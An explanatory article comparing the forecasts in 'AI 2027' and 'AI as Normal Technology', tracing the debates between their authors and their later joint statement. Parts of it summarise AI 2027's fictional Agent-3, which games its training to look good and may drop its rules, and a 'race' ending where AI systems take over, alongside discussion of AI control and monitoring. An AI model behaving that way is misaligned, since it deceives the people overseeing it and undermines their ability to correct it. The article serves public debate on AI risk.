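# What the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology jointly predict, and where their forecasts part

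## Who are the two camps, and what does each expect from AI?

In April 2025 two groups of researchers published opposing accounts of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and surpass people at every task by the end of 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and expect its large effects to take decades. Readers paired the two texts, although their publication twelve days apart was a coincidence. A symposium at the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had set the date of the second, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

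*AI 2027* comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, an American policy research institute. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, which advises American policymakers. Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard at the time. The blogger Scott Alexander joined as a part-time volunteer, as he says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and rewrote the group's material as a story.

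The other camp has two members, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who had earlier written the book *AI Snake Oil*.

### From coding agents to superintelligence

AI 2027 follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which stays a few months ahead of its rivals. In mid-2025 the industry begins to sell AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps rather than only answering questions. They are unreliable at errands such as ordering a burrito, but the ones that write code already save some programmers hours or days. OpenBrain then decides to train its next systems mainly to help with AI research. It builds data centres large enough to train a model using 10²⁸ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). AI 2027 estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵.

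By early 2026 in the *AI 2027* scenario, a system named Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, meaning its discovery of better training methods, by 50%. *AI 2027* expresses this as a multiplier of 1.5, so one week of research with AI yields as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier leaves out the gains from buying more computing hardware, which *AI 2027* counts as roughly the other half of AI progress. Later versions of Agent-1 raise the multiplier to 2, and Agent-2, which is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, raises it to 3 in January 2027. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February. In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help produce Agent-3, which writes code better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times their normal speed.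 Yet the multiplier rises only to 4, because *AI 2027* assumes that other parts of research become bottlenecks and that each extra programmer adds less than the last.

AI 2027 describes recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. If the loop speeds up sharply, people in the field call it an intelligence explosion. The paper does not assume the loop will continue forever. It estimates that if research ran 100 times faster, work that would take ordinary scientists five to ten years would take 18 to 37 days, and then the same diminishing returns and physical limits would set in.

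Over the rest of 2027, the systems go from doing most of an OpenBrain engineer's job to outdoing all humans at all tasks. AI far beyond human ability is usually called superintelligence, but the two camps later adopted a term with a somewhat lower bar, strong AGI (artificial general intelligence). *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in Asterisk that members of both camps signed, defines strong AGI as AI that learns, adapts, works autonomously and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything they can do, but faster and more cheaply. For an employer, it would be like a remote colleague who can join the accounts department on Monday and the legal department on Tuesday, needs no supervision in either, and costs less than the existing staff.

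*AI 2027* has two endings, called "race" and "slowdown". The problem behind both is visible by April 2027. OpenBrain's safety team cannot set Agent-3's goals directly; it can only train the system and watch what it does. Training has made Agent-3 good at producing work that looks good to the company, whether or not it is. Its behaviour in tests is consistent with having absorbed the company's rules, but also with a system that will drop them when circumstances change. In the race ending, AI systems take over. *On different worldviews*, a blog commentary, sums up the story's outcome as human extinction within a few years. The authors wrote the race ending first and added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful one, but they recommend neither.

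For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extended existing trends. One trend came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and reports their time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the figures AI 2027 used, the horizon for coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the doubling time kept shrinking, systems in March 2027 could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person years. Its authors were much less confident in their forecast beyond 2026, and thought it plausible that events could run about five times slower or faster than in the scenario.

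The scenario was also quicker than most of its authors expected. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but they put more than half of the total probability on later years. Their median forecasts, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were therefore later than 2027. The Asterisk statement gives the medians of April 2025 as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen, and these have moved since. On the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began to write. The year in the title is therefore best read as a fast case that the authors took seriously.

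### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor start from what happens to a technology after it is invented. They adapt older theory on how innovations spread, and divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage, a way to measure it, and the things that slow it down.

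| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herd around popular ideas |
| Product development | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much the product helps its users | The "last mile" of engineering; capable systems that are not yet reliable |
| Early adoption by users | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety concerns |
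| Structural adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A benchmark, mentioned in the first row, is in effect an exam for AI systems, with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a scoring rule. A high score is some evidence of capability but much weaker evidence of usefulness. Narayanan gives the example of the bar exam, which AI can pass, although lawyers don't answer bar exam questions in their daily work.

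The last two stages together make up diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use by people, firms and governments. In the 1990s, for example, people heard about home internet access years before they had it. They waited for computers to become cheaper, tried the web at work or at a friend's house, bought a machine, and only then began to change how they shopped or read the news. Chatbots reach people without that wait, because a company can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of users on the day of release. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deployment and insist that it is only one step in diffusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they point out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan's slides report that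 40% of American adults use generative AI, but that this use fills only an estimated 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Both figures in the slides date from 2024, so they show the start of diffusion and not its current state.

The last row is the slowest. Factories had to reorganise before they gained much from electricity, and some institutions barely change at all. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite obvious drawbacks. In fields where errors are dangerous, caution adds further delay. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its maker's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes this passage to dispute it.

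The stages also feed back into one another. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from text on the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption also holds back invention. Self-driving cars are his example. Each improvement let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but safety limited how far each round could go, and the process took decades.

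*AI as Normal Technology* draws its main claim from this: benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Governments, firms and individuals therefore have many opportunities to intervene, and the speed of invention matters less than it seems to. The paper expects jobs to change a great deal, with more and more of human work consisting of specifying what AI systems should do and keeping them under control. It recommends a policy of resilience, meaning institutions that can absorb shocks nobody foresaw. It presents all this as its median outcome and attaches no probabilities. It does not guess what comes after such a world, just as someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have prepared for factories but not for computers.

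The word "normal" in AI as Normal Technology has caused some confusion. Its authors count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they do not use the word to mean trivial or even predictable. They note that chatbots have already had social effects that surprised most observers, such as the popularity of AI companions. They concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a plainer title.

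### Two common misreadings

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* predicts that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly. Many readers instead take the normal technology view to be a prediction that capabilities will stall, and interest in the essay surged after GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, disappointed some of its users. The guide calls this reaction strange and asks readers not to treat a weak product launch as evidence for its thesis. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough or a high benchmark score should not count against it, which makes the thesis harder to test with news from the laboratories.

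*AI 2027* predicts that AI progress will accelerate continuously. Some readers make the opposite mistake about it, believing it predicts a sudden jump on the day an AI system first improves itself. AI Futures Project replied, "There are no discontinuities in our model." The multiplier climbs from 1.5 to 2, 3 and 4 between early 2026 and March 2027.

Growth can be smooth and still become extreme. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. If each doubling instead takes a tenth less time than the one before, the intervals are 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and even an endless series of them adds up to only 40 months. The curve has no break before month 40, but it rises without limit as that month approaches. No real trend could follow it to the end. AI 2027 holds that AI progress may follow such a curve for long enough to matter, while AI as Normal Technology doubts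 that the rest of society would keep pace.

### The exchanges in order

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations over the past year. The main dates in the exchange between the two camps are these:

- **November 2024 to summer 2025:** Kapoor debates Kokotajlo, Narayanan debates Kokotajlo, and Kapoor debates Lifland.
- **3 April 2025:** The AI Futures Project publishes *AI 2027*.
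- **15 April 2025:** Narayanan and Kapoor publish *AI as Normal Technology*.
- **July 2025:** Kapoor and Larsen attend a two-day workshop at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.
- **Summer 2025:** The AI Futures Project publishes its written reply to the essay.
- **Between August and November 2025:** Narayanan and Kapoor publish their guide to the essay.
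- **12 November 2025:** Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) publish the joint statement in Asterisk Magazine.
- **3 August 2026:** AXRP releases its interview with Lifland, in which the other camp takes no part.

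## What did the moderated debates put on record?

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* are hard to compare because the first is full of dates while the second attaches no probabilities to its predictions. In the debates, each side had to answer the other's questions, and sometimes answered with numbers. The clearest pair of numbers came from a conversation held five months before either text appeared.

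### Fifty per cent against one per cent

In November 2024 Kokotajlo and Narayanan were guests on Entanglements, a podcast from the science magazine Undark. Its hosts, the editor Brooke Borel and the science journalist Anna Rothschild, invite two experts who disagree and look for common ground between them. Borel interviewed each man alone and then brought the two together. The question was the title of the episode, Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*

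Kokotajlo put the chance of that at roughly 20%, and the chance of some kind of catastrophe at about 70%. Narayanan answered no. The year before, Kokotajlo, but not Narayanan, had signed a one-sentence open letter that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The programme defined AGI as AI that can do every economically valuable task on its own, a definition that, according to Borel, both guests accepted. Kokotajlo saw a 50% chance that someone would have such a system by the end of 2027. He then asked Narayanan for his probability of AGI by 2029 or 2030. Narayanan would give only an upper bound, 1%, and added that he would find one in a million easier to believe.

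The forecasts conflict even though their deadlines differ. Kokotajlo gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and Narayanan gave it 1% by 2030. A forecast for 2030 must be at least as high as the same person's forecast for 2027, so at either date Kokotajlo's probability was at least fifty times Narayanan's. If AGI arrives by the end of 2027, a listener who trusted both men equally at the start should favour Kokotajlo by at least fifty to one. If it does not, the listener should favour Narayanan by only about two to one, because he gave that outcome at least 99% and Kokotajlo gave it 50%. Kokotajlo offered a stricter test himself, saying he would be wrong if the events he described had not happened by 2030.

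Kokotajlo and Narayanan also understood their shared definition of AGI slightly differently. Kokotajlo's own description covered only work that people do by thinking, by talking or at a computer. Such a system might be unable to dance because it had no legs, although he expected it to get them fairly soon. Narayanan spoke of automating any economically valuable task, so that people would technically not need to work. A world with superb AI lawyers but no robot plumbers would meet Kokotajlo's description but not Narayanan's. This difference can explain only a little of the gap between their forecasts, since Narayanan did not base his doubts on robots.

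To explain his 50%, Kokotajlo described a scenario step by step so that Narayanan could say where he stopped believing it. The scenario was much like the one later published in *AI 2027*. Within a few years, AI systems write research code well but lack research taste, the ability to choose informative experiments and interpret the results correctly. Once the companies have trained their systems to have it, AI does all the research, at least ten times faster than in 2024. The systems may still be poor lawyers or therapists, but at that pace they soon gain the missing skills. Kokotajlo thought superintelligence would probably arrive less than a year after the automated research engineer.

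Despite his 1% estimate, Narayanan accepted some of this. He saw a "nontrivial chance" of automated AI research within the next five or ten years, although he was unimpressed by what AI systems could do in that area at the time. He considered AI research one of the easiest kinds of work to automate, and far less complex than a doctor's work. He disagreed with Kokotajlo about what would follow. He argued that there was a huge gap between automating AI research and mastering the skills of thousands of different professions, and that social factors would impede technical progress itself.

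Narayanan did not say how likely AGI would be by 2030 if companies automated AI research, but his two answers imply an upper limit. If "nontrivial" means a 10% chance of automated AI research by 2030, and AGI by then has at most a 1% chance, then AGI would follow in time in at most one in ten of the cases where companies automate their research. Kokotajlo expected AGI to follow almost as a matter of course, so his 50% for AGI was also roughly his probability for automated research. On these assumptions, their probabilities differ by a factor of five for automated AI research, and by a factor of ten for AGI following it by 2030.

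Kokotajlo pressed Narayanan on the second of these, saying that automated researchers would find new paradigms, including systems that learn on the job as fast as people do. Narayanan replied that he could not rule this out by logic but thought it unlikely. Kokotajlo asked whether "possible" meant 10% or one in a million. Narayanan said perhaps 1%, and added that this was only one of many unlikely things that had to happen.

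This explains how he could find one in a million reasonable. Three independent steps, each with a probability of 1%, have a joint probability of one in a million. But in Kokotajlo's account the steps are not independent, because automated research makes the later breakthroughs likely. Anyone who accepts the first step should therefore raise the probability of the rest. Neither man put the disagreement in these terms, but this is the most direct way to state it.

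Narayanan had given his general reasons for doubt before the two met. He said people have been predicting imminent human-level AI for seventy years and have been wrong each time. In the late 1950s, the New York Times reported that computers would soon walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence, quoting people behind an early neural network (a design loosely modelled on brain cells). Those designs could never have come close to human flexibility, so the forecasters had misjudged the technology as well as the date. He described progress as a stack of S-shaped curves, in which each approach improves quickly and then levels off until a new one takes over. While an approach is improving quickly, its progress looks exponential. He said that companies on the current curve were already feeding language models all the data on the internet.

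He also argued that language models cannot adapt beyond their training data. He said they play chess reasonably well because the internet holds billions of recorded games. If the rook's move were changed, Narayanan said, a human player would adapt, but a language model is fundamentally incapable of doing so. He was speaking of the models of late 2024. The chess argument is more useful than the historical one because anyone can test it on later models. Past failures make any new prediction of AGI less likely to be right, but the same failures would also have preceded a correct prediction.

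### More agreement on policy than on dates

Borel then asked about alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Narayanan was glad that people worked on it but did not want safety to depend on it. He said that if "we're ever in a position where we're relying on alignment to keep us safe," the battle is already lost. He argued that human brains are black boxes too, and that society protects itself with locks and laws instead of inspecting everyone's intentions. He also argued that defenders cannot align an adversary's AI systems because they do not control them.

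Kokotajlo had just agreed with Borel that alignment would become important once AGI existed. He then softened his position and wondered whether two years at OpenAI had lowered his standards. He said it would be better to have some reason for confidence besides the hope that training had produced the right goals. The problem was worse because he thought interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network, needed about ten more years at its 2024 pace, well past his date for AGI.

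Narayanan suggested that he and Kokotajlo might find it easier to agree on policy than on facts. Kokotajlo called this a bold claim, given how differently they judged the size of the technology's effects. He tested it by proposing laws that would force AI companies to keep the public and the government informed of what their systems can do, without making them publish their algorithms. Narayanan strongly supported the proposal. Kokotajlo thought such laws would give early warning of AGI and spread power beyond the companies and the executive branch, while Narayanan thought they would help against the harms he was concerned about.

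They were less hopeful about agreement between countries. Kokotajlo expected no major treaty until the world was already in a huge crisis. Narayanan thought transparency, though hard to achieve, was more achievable than a body like the United Nations with control over AI development. At the end, both said they had agreed more than they expected.

### Lifland and Kapoor on the future of work

On 6 May 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, held a debate between Lifland and Kapoor, moderated by the group's McKenna Fitzgerald. A written account by dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, gives no probabilities from either speaker. According to the account, Lifland granted that the slow path Kapoor described was plausible, but he still thought it much more likely that rapid progress would continue and soon produce an AI remote worker far faster than a human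 one. Both men agreed that AGI would not arrive overnight.

Kapoor argued that AI does some kinds of work very well and others badly, a pattern some researchers call the jagged frontier. An employer therefore cannot simply replace a worker with such a system. The firm has to reorganize its work around what the system does well, which is the slowest stage in the normal technology account. Lifland's side argues that profit and the race between the United States and China would push firms and governments to overcome the obstacles. In *AI 2027*, both countries set up special economic zones where some of those obstacles are removed.

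The sharpest exchange was about what people will do at work. Kapoor held to the essay's view that people would increasingly supervise AI systems and check their output. Lifland accepted that such jobs would exist, but only for a short time, until AI systems became better at checking too. For example, if AI drafts a law firm's contracts and lawyers review them, Kapoor's view implies that this division of labour could last, while Lifland's implies that it ends when another AI system finds more errors than the lawyers do. Until then, the firm would be consistent with both forecasts.

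As in the Undark conversation, both sides wanted more transparency about what AI models can do. Lifland and Kapoor also wanted a government better equipped to handle disruptions such as a sudden loss of jobs. In a commentary on the debate, dkalish criticises AI as Normal Technology for giving little attention to the rivalry with China, which took up much of the next debate.

### Does a slight advantage add up to an explosion?

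Kokotajlo and Narayanan met again for a discussion of about seventy minutes, hosted by Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, who had prepared seven topics on whether AI is a normal technology. Bankless published it as *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* on 4 June 2025. The guests' names are swapped in the Bankless transcript but correct in the Limitless Podcast one.

Kokotajlo began by asking Narayanan where his story would diverge from *AI 2027* if he had a year to write his own scenario. Narayanan answered that 2027 would look more or less like 2025 and that the world would then change gradually, over decades. Kokotajlo said that he also expected 2027 to look much like 2025. In his scenario, AI capabilities advance rapidly inside the companies in 2027, but the rest of the economy doesn't change until 2028. An ordinary-looking economy in 2027 would therefore fit both forecasts.

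Narayanan was reluctant to write a single scenario, since human choices would decide among many possible futures, but he did sketch the future of the software industry. Once AI can build large business applications with little human help, he said, writing one program for hundreds of companies will seem silly. Software firms will make a product for a single company, a team or even one person, and engineers will mainly find out what that client needs. Kokotajlo did not dispute that AI would do the coding, but he expected automated coding to start the loop of self-improvement, which would overtake the gradual change in the software industry.

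He then asked whether superintelligence would come within a decade. Narayanan rejected the premise, contrasting chess with writing. Human chess players are limited by how much they can compute, so a faster machine beats them easily. But people disagree about what good writing is, and writers need knowledge of the world, some of which nobody can gain without experiments on real people. There is also probably a ceiling on how persuasive any text can be. Narayanan held that most work is like writing, so a million copies of an AI system running at fifty times human speed would not make things go a million times faster. Kokotajlo agreed that the speedup would not be a million-fold and said that his estimates were far lower.

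His definition of superintelligence also allowed for such ceilings. He defined it as an AI agent that is better than the best humans at every relevant cognitive task, though not necessarily much better. If there is a hard limit to good writing just above the best human writer, a system at that limit still qualifies.

Narayanan objected that nobody would expect the economy to grow tenfold if people became a little better at something, and he asked where the dramatic acceleration would come from. Kokotajlo began his reply with AI research, the only field for which his group had estimated a number. The group estimated that AI research would go about 25 times faster once AI systems are slightly better than the best human researchers.

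Kokotajlo's group arrived at the figure of 25 partly by asking researchers at AI companies how much slower their work would go with less computing power. The group then imagined a company whose staff think thirty times faster but whose computers run no faster. Each working day, as the staff experience it, comes with a thirtieth of the usual computing power. The net gain is thirty divided by the slowdown this shortage causes, so a threefold slowdown would leave a tenfold gain. This method alone would give 25 only if the shortage slowed researchers by a factor of 1.2. Kokotajlo said his group had combined it with other estimates, including one that looked for savings at each stage of research, and had then lowered the result somewhat. The figure of 25 thus depends heavily on how much research can be done by thinking when experiments are scarce. Kokotajlo described the calculations as hasty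 and back-of-the-envelope.

For work outside AI research he had only a rule of thumb. In many fields, he said, most professionals perform at a similar level, a few do the same job in half the time, and the very best need perhaps a quarter of the time. If performance thins out this slowly at the top, it would be a strange coincidence for the physical limit to lie just above the best person yet observed. He guessed that SpaceX makes progress about five times faster than Boeing. For the whole economy, he started from the American factories that switched from cars to planes in the Second World War, and assumed that superintelligent managers would need a fifth to a third of the time. The United States was at war for about 45 months, which gives 9 to 15 months. He therefore estimated roughly a year for a fully automated economy, where Narayanan would expect decades.

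Narayanan thought the comparison measured the wrong thing. People expected the internet to make office work ten times faster because it replaced a trip to the library with an instant search, but looking things up was only one step in a longer process. Similarly, a surgeon who works twice as fast does not make a hospital twice as fast. If AI does half the work of a job instantly and the other half takes as long as before, the job takes half the time, and a faster AI system cannot shorten it further. Narayanan applied the argument to each job, where the slowest task becomes the bottleneck, and to the whole economy, where the least productive sector does.

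He also accused Kokotajlo of contradicting himself, since AI could hardly be both only slightly better than the best humans and far beyond them. Kokotajlo answered that it depends on the field. The best researchers may be orders of magnitude more productive than typical ones, while the best plumber may be only twice as fast as an ordinary one. He added that people sometimes find a way around bottlenecks, and that the comparison with SpaceX already includes them, because SpaceX also had to buy machines, install them and fix its assembly lines. This is a fair answer to the example of the surgeon, but it is less convincing for the whole economy, because a rocket company can avoid many slow institutions that a country cannot.

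About halfway through, Hoffman complained that he could not tell where the two guests disagreed. Kokotajlo suggested that Narayanan did not think superintelligence would come that soon, or that it would transform the economy that fast if it did come. Narayanan agreed, and added that he doubted superintelligence would ever exist under some definitions.

### Capability, power and the race with China

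The second half of the debate was about who would allow any of this to happen. Narayanan distinguished capability, what an AI system can do, from power, the permissions people give it. He argued that society can have very capable systems and still refuse to let them own wealth, hold legal authority or run factories unsupervised. Kokotajlo agreed that the two are separable in principle but expected them to arrive together in practice. He predicted that a company that already had superintelligence would tell the government that China was about to release its own, and the government would cut regulations and let the company proceed.

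Kokotajlo compared AI systems to a million aliens who land on Earth, are slightly better than the best humans at everything, and double their number every six months. He said they would soon compete with humanity. At that rate, they would number about eight billion after thirteen doublings, or six and a half years. Narayanan said the analogy showed him where he disagreed. He argued that AI systems multiply and run their own affairs only if people let them, and that people don't have to. He also objected to picturing humans on one side and AI on the other, because that assumes all AI systems will collude, and he said the best defence against a malfunctioning AI system is another AI system.

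The discussion then turned to control, which means building permissions, monitoring and other safeguards around an AI system on the assumption that it cannot be trusted. Both men favoured it. Kokotajlo doubted that the AI companies would have such safeguards ready in time, because they would invest too little in them during an intelligence explosion. Narayanan thought the companies mattered much less than this implied. He expected law firms and hospitals to develop controls suited to their own work because liability would force them to. He cited Air Canada, which had to compensate a customer who lost money because its customer service chatbot gave out wrong information. Another sign was a new company that sells insurance against chatbot mistakes.

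Kokotajlo accepted that this kind of caution was at work in 2025, but he did not expect it to last once superintelligence arrived. If *AI 2027* came true exactly, he said, Narayanan would spend 2028 writing op-eds against handing factories to AI systems, and the president would shout him down with talk of beating China. Narayanan replied that businesses would not lose out by keeping AI under oversight. He said that in fields such as law and medicine, unsupervised AI would be only slightly more efficient than supervised AI, and most companies would not take huge safety risks for such a small gain.

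The Air Canada case supports Narayanan's point that a firm will be careful when a customer can trace a loss back to it and sue. It is less relevant to Kokotajlo's fear about a government that wants fast deployment for national security. Such a government can change the liability rules, which would remove the pressure that worked on the airline.

Narayanan worried that *AI 2027* might help start the race, because if enough people believe that China will suspend every restraint to build superintelligence, they will demand that the United States do the same. He described *AI as Normal Technology* as both a prediction and a prescription not to behave as if in wartime. Kokotajlo called the risk of starting a race his "number one concern" about the scenario, and said that if he came to regret *AI 2027* on his deathbed, this would probably be the reason. He was gambling that the companies were heading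 for superintelligence anyway and that a public warning would do more good than harm.

Each man also said how his view would change if he were wrong about timing. Narayanan said that if very powerful AI did arrive by the end of 2027, he would have been massively wrong, and if control research had not sped up along with it, "we're in a bad place." Kokotajlo said he would feel much more optimistic if superintelligence were another fifteen years away, because research on control and alignment would have time to mature. Their views of the danger therefore depend partly on when they expect powerful AI to arrive, and Narayanan is calm about control in large part because he expects there to be time to develop it.

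### The world in 2030

Adams closed by asking what 2030 would look like. Narayanan expected some jobs to change radically, perhaps with massive displacement, but in most jobs he expected tasks to be automated gradually, one after another. He did not foresee large-scale job replacement by that year. He expected faster disruption outside the labour market, as people formed relationships with AI companions, colleges questioned what they were still teaching, and artists argued over what counts as art. He also expected competition between the great powers to increase, but was cautiously optimistic that diplomacy could prevent an all-out race.

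Kokotajlo thought the world would probably be "utterly radically transformed" by 2030. He had already moved his central date for the scenario's events from 2027 to 2028. He expected a self-sustaining robot economy within about a year of superintelligence. By this he meant that mines, factories, chip plants and data centres, taken together, would no longer need people for any essential part and could keep growing without any humans. People might still work there, and the machines might still obey human orders. Asked to imagine being wrong, he described an AI wave that peters out, leaving behind many useful applications of language models, without AI ever properly taking over AI research. In that case, he said, he would perhaps agree with Narayanan.

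Narayanan objected that hardly anyone outside Silicon Valley wants either the good or the bad version of this future, so it could happen only if democratic control collapsed. Kokotajlo asked whether that made him an ally of PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of advanced AI. Narayanan replied that stopping AI development would require the state to intervene against the normal course of events. He said the future in *AI 2027* instead requires state support, through subsidies and special economic zones, and the public can refuse to pay for it.

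Kokotajlo found this too hopeful once the companies had superintelligence, because the systems would then be better lobbyists than any human. He said he would probably retire at that point, which the scenario reaches by about March 2028. Narayanan said he would give up even before superintelligence existed if national policy came to be organised around the race to AGI.

### Kokotajlo against Kapoor, and against a third view

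Kokotajlo also debated Kapoor in 2025. AI Futures Project linked to this debate and the year's other two in its written reply to the normal technology authors, and thanked both men for their effort in the exchange. In the reply, the group also said it expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, which from the summer of 2025 means between 2027 and 2035. That window is much wider than the title *AI 2027* suggests. If there is no such loop in 2030, the promise Kokotajlo made on Undark's podcast will have been broken, but his group's written forecast could still prove correct.

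Kapoor and Kokotajlo met again before a live audience at the Yerba Buena Center for the Arts in San Francisco. Hard Fork (2026), a New York Times technology podcast, released the recording on 19 June 2026, seven months after the two camps published their joint statement. The programme still presented the guests as opponents. Kapoor argued that AI will spread through society as a normal technology does, while Kokotajlo argued that an unprecedented acceleration is imminent.

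A debate on 27 November 2026 adds a third view to compare with those of the two camps. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Patel (2026) brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress than Kokotajlo does but did not write *AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo gave a chance above 50%, and Erdil around 20%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

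Patel had planned a debate and was surprised by how much his guests agreed. Neither thought the difference between 20% and 50% was very important, since the world needs a plan at either level. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will one day need a global treaty on superintelligence. They disagreed about how future AI systems would treat people they far outnumber, and about how reassuring it is that current systems mostly seem nice.

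Erdil also expected that by the end of 2027 there would be AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and AI that can control a robot well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. These predictions are easier to check than anything Narayanan or Kokotajlo said about that year.

Erdil expects the standard economy to last for more than another decade, but he still gives an explosion before 2029 a 20% chance. A person can therefore think slow change is most likely and still prepare for fast change. Narayanan's 1% bound gave much less reason to prepare, at least in November 2024, though it covered a different event and date.

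### Where the forecasts diverge

The table pairs the opposing forecasts. Some pairs are about the same event and cannot both be right, while in others the speakers were partly talking about different things.

| Debate | Event, as the speakers defined it | Faster forecast | Slower forecast | Did both mean the same event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undark, November 2024 | AGI: AI that can do every economically valuable task | Kokotajlo: 50% by the end of 2027 | Narayanan: at most 1% by 2029 or 2030 | Nearly; Kokotajlo's own description left out physical work |
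| Undark, November 2024 | AI systems automate AI research | Kokotajlo: in the next few years, with superintelligence soon after and all of it by 2030 | Narayanan: a "nontrivial chance" within five to ten years | Yes for the research; Narayanan did not expect the rest to follow |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2025, as told by dkalish | People monitor and check the work of AI systems | Lifland: a brief transition | Kapoor: a continuing role for people; no end date | Yes, but neither gave a year |
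| Limitless Podcast, June 2025 | Superintelligence: AI better than the best humans at every relevant cognitive task | Kokotajlo: about 2028 | Narayanan: not within that time, and on some definitions never | No; Narayanan disputed the concept |
| Limitless Podcast, June 2025 | AI transforms the economy | Kokotajlo: about a year after superintelligence | Narayanan: decades | Partly; Kokotajlo counted from superintelligence, Narayanan from the present |
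| Limitless Podcast, June 2025 | The state of the world in 2030 | Kokotajlo: probably transformed, with a self-sustaining robot economy | Narayanan: no large-scale job replacement | Yes |
| Patel, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert | Kokotajlo: over 50% | Erdil: around 20% | Yes |

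## How was the joint statement written, and what does it say?

The joint statement grew out of a closed-door workshop in July 2025 on how far AI systems might take over AI research. The research centre CSET invited people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Larsen attended from the *AI 2027* camp and Kapoor from the normal technology camp. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also attended. According to a footnote in Asterisk, they spent two days looking for near-term questions on which the camps held strong and opposite views, and were surprised to find none.

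*When AI Builds AI*, the workshop report (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), confirms that the points of agreement came out of discussions at the day-and-a-half workshop. But three of the statement's five eventual signatories, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Narayanan, did not attend it. Carlini brought the group together and wrote a first draft from his conversations with them at the workshop, at a conference called The Curve, and elsewhere. The five then went through the draft a few times, rewriting it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

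In *What I Saw Around The Curve*, Pariser describes a session at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, where Kapoor and *AI 2027*'s lead author set out what they agreed on in 2025. They gave two numbers that are not in the joint statement. Both thought that the coding tasks AI can carry out alone might become four times as large within a year, and that AI revenue might reach $60–70 billion a year in 2026. Fourfold growth in a year means a doubling every six months, which is between the two METR doubling times that *AI 2027* used, four months and seven.

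The two men still disagreed about recursive self-improvement, which Kapoor's side considers a long way off, if it ever happens. Even so, Pariser came away thinking that the normal technology authors expect faster progress than people often assume. In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht mentions a three-hour session at the same conference between Kapoor and people who expect fast progress.

The finished text has eleven numbered points, five predictions and six about policy. The signatories write "we" where they agree and use first names where they don't, and they put some of their sharpest differences in the eight footnotes. Scott Alexander and Romeo Dean, who also worked on *AI 2027*, did not sign, so when the statement refers to the *AI 2027* team, it means Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen.

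### A normal technology until strong AGI

All five signatories accept that AI is, broadly speaking, a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They reason that a person who loses one task to AI can probably switch to another. In Asterisk they apply the same reasoning to AI research, where automating one part of the process makes another part the bottleneck, so research speeds up, but not dramatically. They expect that, until strong AGI arrives, AI will work mostly as a tool that cannot run on its own for long. They expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, as they come to trust the systems and build the infrastructure and new routines they need.

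This is a large concession from the *AI 2027* team, and it does not quite fit their scenario. In *AI 2027*, AI systems quadruple the speed of algorithmic progress by March 2027, well before they can do everything a person can. Many readers would call a fourfold speed-up dramatic.
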